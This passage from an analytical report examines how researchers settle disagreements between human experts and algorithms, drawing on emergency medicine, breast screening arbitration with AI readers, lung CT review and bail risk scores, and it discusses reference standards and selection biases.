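Mullainathan and Obermeyer also tried to find out why doctors made these errors. They built a series of statistical models with increasing numbers of variables and compared how well each predicted blockages and the doctors' decisions. The best model of blockages used 224 variables, while the best model of the decisions used 49. The doctors weighed those 49 fairly well, but they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain and neglected many small clues that add up. Their judgments seem to have been too simple, whereas Dawes, Faust and Meehl had suggested that people predict less accurately than formulas because they make their judgments too complicated.

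### A test for private information

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could show that the doctors knew something extra because some of the ECGs were on file. Often the extra information isn't recorded anywhere. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that can detect that such information exists without identifying what it is.

The researchers take past cases with records of the facts available to the algorithm, the person's prediction and the outcome. They pair cases in which all those facts are identical or nearly so. For each pair they toss a coin, and on heads they swap the person's two predictions. Then they count the errors in the shuffled predictions, and repeat the procedure perhaps 1,000 times.

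If the person used only the facts the algorithm had, with some random inconsistency, swapping the two predictions would not change their accuracy on average. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the person was probably responding to something else that affects the outcome. The share of shuffled sets that are at least as accurate as the real one is the p-value, the chance of a result this good if the person had no extra information. The test needs no assumption about how the algorithm works, because no algorithm can distinguish two cases with identical inputs.

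Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. The standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. Alur and colleagues treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

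The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome, so swapping the decisions changed nothing. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did well, and in two they had done the reverse. If the doctors had used no information beyond the nine facts, the expected split would have been about 22 to 22. The difference from that split had a p-value below 0.001.

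The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score ignores. Some of the extra information may also have come from seeing exact laboratory values, which the score sorts into bands. But Alur and colleagues got similar results when they coded the facts in other ways.

A more serious worry is that the decision can influence the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to have an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home, which would make the decision to admit look like a good prediction. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. But in these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and counting readmissions picks up many patients who went home too soon. Any remaining effect would have to be large to produce a split of 42 to 2.

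The test is also a poor measure of how much the extra information helps. Random swapping would add only about 40 errors among these 2,000 patients, or two percentage points, partly because the doctors sent so few people home.

### Why the less accurate side can still help

The score looks more accurate than the doctors at most of the cut-offs that Alur and colleagues tried.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
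|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The last column gives equal weight to a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital. By that measure, the best rule is to admit only patients who score above 7, but no emergency department would accept a rule that sends home 27% of those who went on to do badly. With the cut-off at 0, where the score admits a few more patients than the doctors did, the doctors do slightly better. Much of the score's apparent superiority therefore comes from using a higher cut-off.

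The less accurate side can still have information that the other lacks. Alur and colleagues show this with a simple model, in which the outcome is the sum of a part that both sides can see and a part that only the expert can see. Suppose two patients have identical laboratory results, which point to a severity of 10. One takes blood thinners, which adds 1, and the other has some protective factor, which subtracts 1, so their true severities are 11 and 9. The algorithm predicts 10 for both and is off by 1 each time. The doctor, who thinks in crude terms, predicts 2 and 0 and is off by 9 each time. Her predictions are much less accurate, but they rank the patients correctly, which the algorithm cannot do. Someone who adjusted the algorithm's 10 using her ranking could get both right, so a hospital shouldn't automate a decision just because the algorithm is more accurate on average.

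### A language model and two specialists

Researchers can also give both sides the same file, so that neither has information the other lacks. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) did this with patients who had bled from a burst brain aneurysm. In the two weeks after such a bleed, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a shortage of blood to parts of the brain that can cause a stroke. In May 2026 the researchers gave written data on 216 patients at a Turkish hospital to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, and to two experienced intensive-care specialists. Each estimated the risk from the first day's data, then again with data from day 3 and again with data from day 5. Three other doctors, who had not seen the predictions, decided from the records who had developed the condition.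 They found 60 cases among the 201 patients they could classify.

The model's area under the ROC curve was between 0.70 and 0.75, and the specialists' areas were between 0.71 and 0.76. Ay and colleagues had decided in advance that a shortfall of up to 0.10 would count as "non-inferior", and the model met that standard at all three stages. But the model gave exact percentages while the specialists chose one of four bands, and a finer scale can raise the area by itself. When the researchers sorted the model's percentages into the same bands, its area on first-day data fell to 0.67, and they could no longer rule out a shortfall of more than 0.10. An existing score for brain swelling on the admission scan reached 0.72, so neither the model nor the specialists did much better than a simple measure.

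The model did give false reassurance less often than the specialists. Among patients who developed the condition, it had rated 3% to 12% as low risk, depending on the stage, compared with 12% to 15% for one specialist and 17% to 23% for the other. But it also rated fewer of the patients who stayed well as low risk (31%, compared with about 53% for the specialists). As in the study of lung clots, counting only the misses could make a lower threshold for flagging risk look like better judgment.

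The model's overall ratings matched each specialist's about as closely as the specialists' matched each other. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 between the model and a specialist and from 0.63 to 0.69 between the two specialists. The model and the specialists agreed less about the reasons for their predictions. All three had to mark whether each of five kinds of evidence, such as inflammation or scan findings, supported their prediction, and the kappa between the model and a specialist was never above 0.36 and was sometimes about zero.

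Ay and colleagues warn against concluding that the model reaches the same answers as doctors by a different route, because the two specialists also agreed little with each other about reasons. When the researchers ran the same cases again, the model's risk ratings hardly changed, but its marks were less consistent, with a kappa as low as 0.50 for one kind of evidence. The marks may be a poor measure of reasoning. Someone trying to settle a dispute between the model and a specialist would have learned little from them, or from the model's stated confidence, which averaged about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

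Giving both sides the same file makes the comparison fair but artificial. A specialist on the ward can examine the patient, and the bleeding study suggests that such contact can matter. The study also left out patients who died or moved to another hospital before day 5, and these were among the sickest.

### When one side's verdict counts as the truth

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, studied far more patients but didn't follow up on what happened to them. They asked seven language models from 2025 to rate the urgency of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department between June 2024 and July 2025, using a five-level scale. The reference standard was the level that the department's own doctors had chosen.

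DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with the doctors most closely, matching their exact urgency level for 59% of patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.47. ChatGPT-5 in Instant mode had the lowest kappa, 0.18. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, by about three quarters of a level for Grok 4.0. Nedos and colleagues call this over-triage. It could equally be under-triage by the doctors, since the study assumed the doctors' level was correct and counted every disagreement as the model's mistake.

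Suppose the doctors chose the right level for 80% of patients. A model that was right about every patient would score 80% in such a study, and a model that copied every choice the doctors made, including the errors, would score 100%. The part of the study on hospital admission, in which Claude Sonnet 4 did best, has the same problem because the standard was the doctors' own decision to admit.

The doctors were probably right in many of these disputes. They could see the patient and measure whatever they wanted, while the models had only the written record, which sometimes left out vital signs. The researchers say vital signs were missing mostly in clearly minor cases, where a doctor could tell at a glance that the patient was well. A model given only a line of text about chest discomfort might reasonably rate the case as more urgent than a doctor who could see the patient would.

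A hospital can still use the results to see how often a model would depart from its doctors' practice, but they can't show whether the model or the doctors are safer to follow. DeepSeek and the doctors chose different levels for more than 14,000 patients. Deaths, return visits and transfers to intensive care among those patients could have helped to show whose ratings were more accurate.

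## Breast screening: disputed cases sent to further readers

Breast screening services settle disagreements between readers every working day, and they record which women are later found to have cancer. In Britain, when the two readers of a mammogram disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review that decides the matter. Some British centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. In Germany, and in the Swedish trial described below, radiologists discuss every woman whom at least one reader flags and try to reach a consensus. When an AI system replaces one of the readers or joins them, the reviewers often have to decide between a human reader's judgement and the AI's.

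The reviewers can be wrong too, so their decision is a poor reference standard. If they recall a woman, further imaging and perhaps a biopsy will usually show whether she has cancer. If they don't, researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer appears. A cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before her next screening appointment is called an interval cancer, and it may be one that the readers missed. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

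An interval cancer may also be one that nobody could have seen at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed outright, 22% had shown slight but significant signs, 20% had shown only vague signs, and 41% had shown none. These figures may overstate how many cancers the original readers could have caught, because a faint shadow is easier to notice when you know that a tumour appeared later.

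### The NHS arbitration study

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used long follow-up to check how arbitrators handle disputes with an AI system. They collected mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and could analyse those of 45,602. Within 39 months, doctors had diagnosed breast cancer in 723 of these women: 352 at the original screening, 136 between screenings and 235 at the next screening round, three years later.

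The researchers then ran two versions of the same service. In the human arm, they used the decisions two NHS readers had made at the time. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's mammography system, version 1.2. Each centre's usual rules determined which cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers made 8,732 arbitration decisions. For cases in the AI arm, the arbitrators could see the first reader's opinion, any mammograms from the previous screening round, and boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. They could not see how suspicious the software had rated each area.

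The table gives the number of women flagged before and after arbitration, worked out from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report. "Before" includes any woman flagged by at least one of the two readers.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
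| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| False alarms (44,879 women without cancer) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but cut sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8%. Altogether, it removed roughly 3,860 false alarms and lost 117 cancers, or about 33 false alarms removed for each cancer lost. In the human arm, the ratio was about 42 to one.

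Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm, but afterwards it was only nine ahead. Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI arm was no worse than the human arm on sensitivity or specificity, but didn't detect cancers earlier. Although the AI arm needed more arbitrations (5,283 versus 3,449), the researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

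NICE's 3% threshold for urgent referrals implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. By that standard, arbitration's 33-to-one exchange did about as much good as harm. The comparison is loose, because NICE's threshold is for patients with symptoms. It also treats every lost cancer as a missed one, although further tests might not have found some of them at the time. The 24 lost cancers that NHS readers had found at the original screening are the clearest mistakes, since they were certainly detectable.

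The 117 include 93 women whom the AI had flagged and the arbitrators cleared. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who stayed free of cancer, so they were right in 96% of the cases in which they overruled it. About 93% of all the cases they arbitrated were free of cancer, so clearing every case would have been right almost as often.

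### Right for the wrong reason

Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women. For 24 of these women, the AI had drawn a box around only the cancer. For 20, it had marked the cancer and something else, and for four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one but not another. For the remaining 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

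Suppose the software draws a box around a harmless spot in a woman's left breast, and two years later she develops a tumour in the right. If results are tallied per woman, this counts as an early catch by the software. But an arbitrator who saw nothing wrong in the box was correct, and recalling her to investigate that spot might only have given her false reassurance.

Some of these catches were luck. Google's system drew at least one box on the mammograms of 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, so a system that drew boxes at random at that rate would also flag about 7% of later cancers. Google's system did much better, flagging 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with cancers found at the next round. Those figures fall to 16% and 15% if we count only boxes in the right place. The system did pick up early signs of some cancers, but nearly half of its apparent early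 detection came from boxes in the wrong place.

Other systems have the same problem. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the AI marked the right place in 35% and the wrong place in 24%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers mammograms of patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 18 of whom had interval cancers. The tool gave ten of the 18 an intermediate or high risk score but marked the cancer in only three.

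*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms, again with 39 months of follow-up. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, against 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The AI's d′ was therefore modestly higher, at 1.68 against 1.51. But if those figures count every flagged woman who had cancer as a correct detection, even when the AI's box was in the wrong place, they overstate how useful its flags would be to someone deciding what to investigate.

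The location of the AI's marks also affects whether the London arbitrators made good decisions. They cleared 2,307 healthy women whom the AI had flagged and 93 with cancer, a ratio of 25 to one. If a missed cancer is 32 times as bad as a needless recall, they should have recalled the whole group. But the AI had correctly marked the cancer in only 48 of the 93, or 57 if it was right about all nine women whose cancer had no recorded position. If only those cancers count, the ratio is between 40 and 48 to one, which is above 32, so clearing the group was the better choice.

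A box that the software draws in the wrong place may still be a sign of risk, if the software is responding to something about the breast as a whole. The sensible response is then a test that doesn't depend on the box, such as an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. The trial suggests that a service can act on the AI's warning without first deciding whose reading was better. It doesn't show that the radiologists had misread the mammograms, since an MRI scan can reveal cancers that a mammogram doesn't show.

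The arbitrators were still wrong to dismiss the boxes that were in the right place. Earlier mammograms may have misled them. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Google's system doesn't analyse earlier images, so the arbitrators had information that the system lacked. But some cancers grow slowly, so an arbitrator who always clears unchanged spots will miss them.

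The arbitrators may also have trusted the software too little. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. Of the 21 who answered a survey after the study, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. They always knew which opinion came from the software, so the study can't separate distrust of AI from doubts about the images. Researchers could separate the two by showing all the arbitrators the same boxes and telling half the arbitrators that a colleague had drawn them.

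### Which flags lead to a recall

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists knew which flags came from AI and recalled a far smaller share of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by radiologists. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's main results. Two radiologists and an AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG version 1.1.6, each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed whether to recall her.

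A later analysis compared outcomes for the different kinds of flag. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is this report's own calculation from their numbers.

| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per woman recalled | Cancers per woman flagged |
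|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |

Women flagged only by one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. This seems to show that the AI's warnings were far better and that the radiologists were wrong to ignore them.

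But the radiologists chose whom to recall. Suppose the AI flags 100 women, of whom five have an obvious lump that both readers overlooked and 95 have nothing that a radiologist can see. If the radiologists recall only the five, a high proportion of them will have cancer, however poor the other 95 flags were. Dividing the cancers by all the women flagged, rather than only those recalled, removes this effect. By that measure, 1.0% of the women flagged only by the AI were found to have cancer, compared with 0.5% of those flagged only by one radiologist. This reduces the AI's advantage from more than sixfold to about twofold. With only 28 cancers in the two groups, even a twofold difference could be due to chance.

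The per-flag calculation has the opposite weakness, because it counts every woman who wasn't recalled as healthy. The radiologists cleared 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. If 1% of them had a cancer that could have been found, that would add 18 cancers and roughly double the AI's yield. Checking this would require data on interval cancers, which the researchers had not yet analysed. They suggested that radiologists relied less on the AI than on one another, but acknowledged that the AI may have flagged signs that were harder for a radiologist to see.

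The other two rows of the table show more about whose agreement predicts cancer. When two radiologists flagged a woman and the AI didn't, the discussion led to a recall more than half the time, but only about one in 70 of the flagged women had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI flagged a woman, a recall was less likely, even though about one in ten of the flagged women had cancer. This is what one would expect if radiologists share more false alarms with one another than with the AI.

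### Extra reviews in Scotland and Germany

In the GEMINI study, run in and around Aberdeen between February and October 2023, radiologists did not see the AI's opinion until they had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to 10,889 women. The AI was version 3 of Mia, the system that flagged Sheila Tooth's mammogram. If Mia flagged a woman whom the radiologists had decided not to recall after routine double reading, two or three senior readers looked at her images again, this time with the AI's marks.

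Mia prompted 1,345 of these extra reviews, about one for every eight women. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra reviews increased the number found by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already been cleared in the usual arbitration.

Readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. When they dismissed a flag, 54% of the time it was because the image had not changed notably since the last mammogram, and 30% of the time it was because the marked area looked benign. Surgical scars and harmless calcium deposits in blood vessels accounted for most of the rest. These are good reasons on the whole, but nobody knows how often the dismissals were wrong, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers isn't available yet.

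With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the reviews would have found cancer. De Vries and colleagues calculated that the stricter threshold would have cut the reviews by 449, from 1,345 to 896, and the recalls from 55 to 45, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers.

In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI system Transpara 1.7.3 to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI sent another 861 women to the consensus discussion, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers. Here are the flags that came only from AI in the three studies.

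| Study | Women flagged only by AI | Share recalled | Cancers per woman recalled | Cancers per woman flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

Among women whom only the AI had flagged, the German radiologists recalled about four times as large a share as the Swedish and Scottish radiologists did, and a much smaller share of those recalled had cancer. But in all three studies, the extra discussion uncovered cancer in roughly one in every 100 women whom only the AI had flagged. So the positive predictive value in Sweden and Scotland was probably high largely because the reviewers were selective. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that AI had no consistent effect on recall rates across six studies, and attributed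 this to differences in thresholds and in how services settle disagreements.

### When the radiologist flags and the AI does not

In the German study, radiologists and Transpara both flagged 362 women, about 25% of whom had cancer. Transpara alone flagged 861 and radiologists alone flagged 1,041. In each of those two groups, about 1.2% had a cancer that doctors then found, so the disagreement alone gave no reason to favour either side.

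The cancers were different, though. Transpara missed 13 that the radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Of the ten that only Transpara found, nine were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. These are small numbers, and on faster-growing cancers in general Transpara did about as well as the average radiologist. But slow-growing and aggressive tumours count equally in a simple tally, and a woman deciding whose warning to act on probably wouldn't consider them equally dangerous. One of the 13 recalls the London study. Transpara had given that woman its highest risk score because of a spot in her right breast, but the cancer was in her left, so Lehnen and colleagues counted it as a miss.

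A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), produced a far more lopsided result. It followed 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with the help of Vara MG, software that labels mammograms "normal" if it rates them very unsuspicious. If it rates a mammogram very suspicious and the radiologist passes it, an alert prompts the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. In the opposite kind of dispute, 8,032 women went to a consensus discussion after the software had labelled their mammograms normal, and 20 turned out to have cancer, or about one in 400.

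So an alert from Vara was about 37 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a radiologist's objection to a "normal" label. Much of this difference comes from the software's thresholds. Vara showed an alert for fewer than 1% of women, whereas Mia's flags in Scotland prompted an extra review for 12%. Vara also gave neither an alert nor a "normal" label in many uncertain cases, which it left to the radiologists. Some of the 204 women would have gone to a consensus discussion anyway, because the other radiologist had flagged them.

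The low figure for the radiologists' objections may also be slightly misleading. Radiologists using the software could see the "normal" label, and they read mammograms with that label in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with no label. If automation bias made them less careful, they and the software may both have missed some cancers, which would show up only as interval cancers. Even so, when a radiologist was suspicious of a mammogram that Vara had labelled normal, it was nearly always a false alarm.

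de Vries and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. They asked what would have happened if nobody had done a second reading whenever the first reader and Mia, set to a more sensitive threshold, both cleared a woman. Recalls would have fallen by 12%, or roughly 60 women, and the service would still have found all 106 cancers. In other words, none of the women recalled only because the second reader disagreed with both had cancer.

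### What MASAI measured

The best evidence that AI can improve a screening service comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, an AI system called Transpara sorted the mammograms by risk, so that two radiologists read those with the highest risk and one read the rest. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

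Over two years, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76 (82 and 93 cancers, according to Lund University). The difference could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the results met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

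Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. Working backwards from sensitivity, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, so finding them sooner could still help. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds.

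MASAI also can't show who is right when a radiologist and the AI disagree, because the trial compared two ways of running a service. The AI group's total of interval cancers combines the software's mistakes, the radiologists' mistakes and the effect of one on the other. A cancer adds one to that total whether the software marked the spot and the radiologist dismissed it, both missed it, or the software rated the mammogram low risk and a second radiologist might have caught it.

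The radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks while reading, so there is no record of what they would have decided alone. Radiologists read the other group's mammograms without AI, but those mammograms came from different women. To judge who is right in a dispute, researchers need separate verdicts from a radiologist and the software on the same mammogram, as well as the woman's outcome. A hospital deciding whether to adopt this way of working doesn't need those data, because MASAI tested that approach directly.

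### When another radiologist is the judge

Follow-up takes years, and asking an expert is quicker. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, did this with 650 chest scans from an American hospital group. They compared the output of an unnamed AI tool with reports by 18 chest radiologists. The tool and the report differed in some way on 546 scans (84%). The researchers judged that the difference could affect the patient's care on 340 of them.

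An experienced chest radiologist then reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report on all but two. If we take this review at face value, the radiologists were right in 99.6% of disputes.

The radiologist who judged the disputes was one of the researchers and could see which findings came from the AI and which from a colleague. If chest radiologists tend to overlook the same nodules or measure them in the same way, he would have repeated their mistakes and counted the AI as wrong.

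The disputes were a biased sample because the 18 radiologists had seen the AI's output before writing their reports. If the tool marked a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, and she added it to her report, the finding would count as an agreement. The tool's most convincing findings would therefore have dropped out of the disputes, leaving those that a radiologist had already seen and rejected. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that access to the AI's output may have made agreement look higher than it was.

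They also seem to have applied the label "actionable" loosely. They generally reserve it for nodules of at least 6 mm, but their examples of actionable nodules that the AI missed include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm. Some of the 340 serious disputes may therefore have been about minor findings.

The tool may well have been as bad as it looks. Radiologists who saw its output and still disagreed with it on most scans presumably had reasons, and a person can easily check some of its errors, such as putting a nodule in the wrong lobe of the lung. But if Warren and colleagues had treated their arbitrators' verdicts as the truth, they would have recorded all 93 overruled cancers as false alarms by the AI. Later scans or biopsies of the disputed nodules could have revealed any similar mistakes for the chest scans.

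## Overriding risk scores in courts and child protection

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial see a score for the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. Some child-protection workers see a similar score when they decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Both can usually override the score, which means departing from the machine's recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that most court scores come from fairly simple statistical formulas, not machine learning. Official records contain thousands of overrides but show the results of only some of them.

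### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge releases a man whom a score rates as dangerous, his later conduct is on record, but if the judge jails a man whom the score rates as safe, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime. This is called the selective labels problem, and it is also why nobody knows what the heart tests that doctors never ordered would have shown.

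Suppose judges release 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of those released miss court or commit a crime. The 170 in jail might all have behaved well or all misbehaved, so the share of the 1,000 who would have misbehaved if released could be anything from 13% to 30%. Researchers can't narrow this range by assuming that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied the two extreme assumptions to real bail cases. The share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

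Courts that assign cases more or less at random make it possible to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. For example, a strict judge might release 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one 90, with 14% of those released by the strict judge and 16% of those released by the lenient one misbehaving. That is 9.8 people for the strict judge and 14.4 for the lenient one. The 20 extra releases led to 4.6 extra cases of misconduct, so an estimated 23% of the people jailed only by the strict judge would have misbehaved if released. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 17% for all defendants.

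The 23% figure depends on the assumption that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus 20 more. That assumption fails if the two judges disagree about who is dangerous. The 17% figure instead depends on the trend across judges holding for the last few defendants, whom even lenient judges jail. Both figures also depend on the assumptions that judges affect defendants' conduct only by releasing or jailing them, and that the assignment of cases is unrelated to risk.

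### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to test an algorithm on past bail cases in New York City. In the simplest version of the comparison, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 70. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm selects the 20 with the highest predicted risk as the ones it would have jailed. Researchers know how the other 70 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them misbehaved than of the 70 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The comparison slightly favours the algorithm, since the lenient judge had already jailed ten people, perhaps using facts that the algorithm lacked.

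In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not only the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people facing minor charges and treated low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

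A model trained only to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did. It applied their habits, good and bad, the same way every time, which suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency.

Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and reached more cautious conclusions. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where judges made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether to replace all their decisions depended on how one weighed crime against jailing.

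These New York judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so they were not overriding it. A judge who sees a score can accept it in ordinary cases and depart from it only when she has information the score doesn't reflect. This might work better than either the judge or the score alone.

### Judges who override a score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, both graded from 1 to 6. The system recommended jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest grade for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations in the defendant's favour. They also overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, either by ordering detention or by setting bail that the defendant didn't pay.

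Counting bad outcomes alone would make strict judges look skilled, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the score would do exactly as well as it did, however many she released. Any gap has to come from defendants whom she and the score ranked differently.

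About 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the score. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The citywide totals also give no sign that judges jailed the more dangerous defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone, which implies that about 9% of the people they jailed would have missed court or been arrested again. The estimate is too rough to show that judges jailed the safer defendants.

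The other 10% of judges did better than the score. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. Angelova and colleagues compared a stronger group of judges with a weaker one. The two groups overrode the score about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. Years of experience and political affiliation made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

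The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used private information. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong sign of risk. They were also more likely to release people whom a pretrial officer had marked as having an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the stronger judges reported giving more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race.

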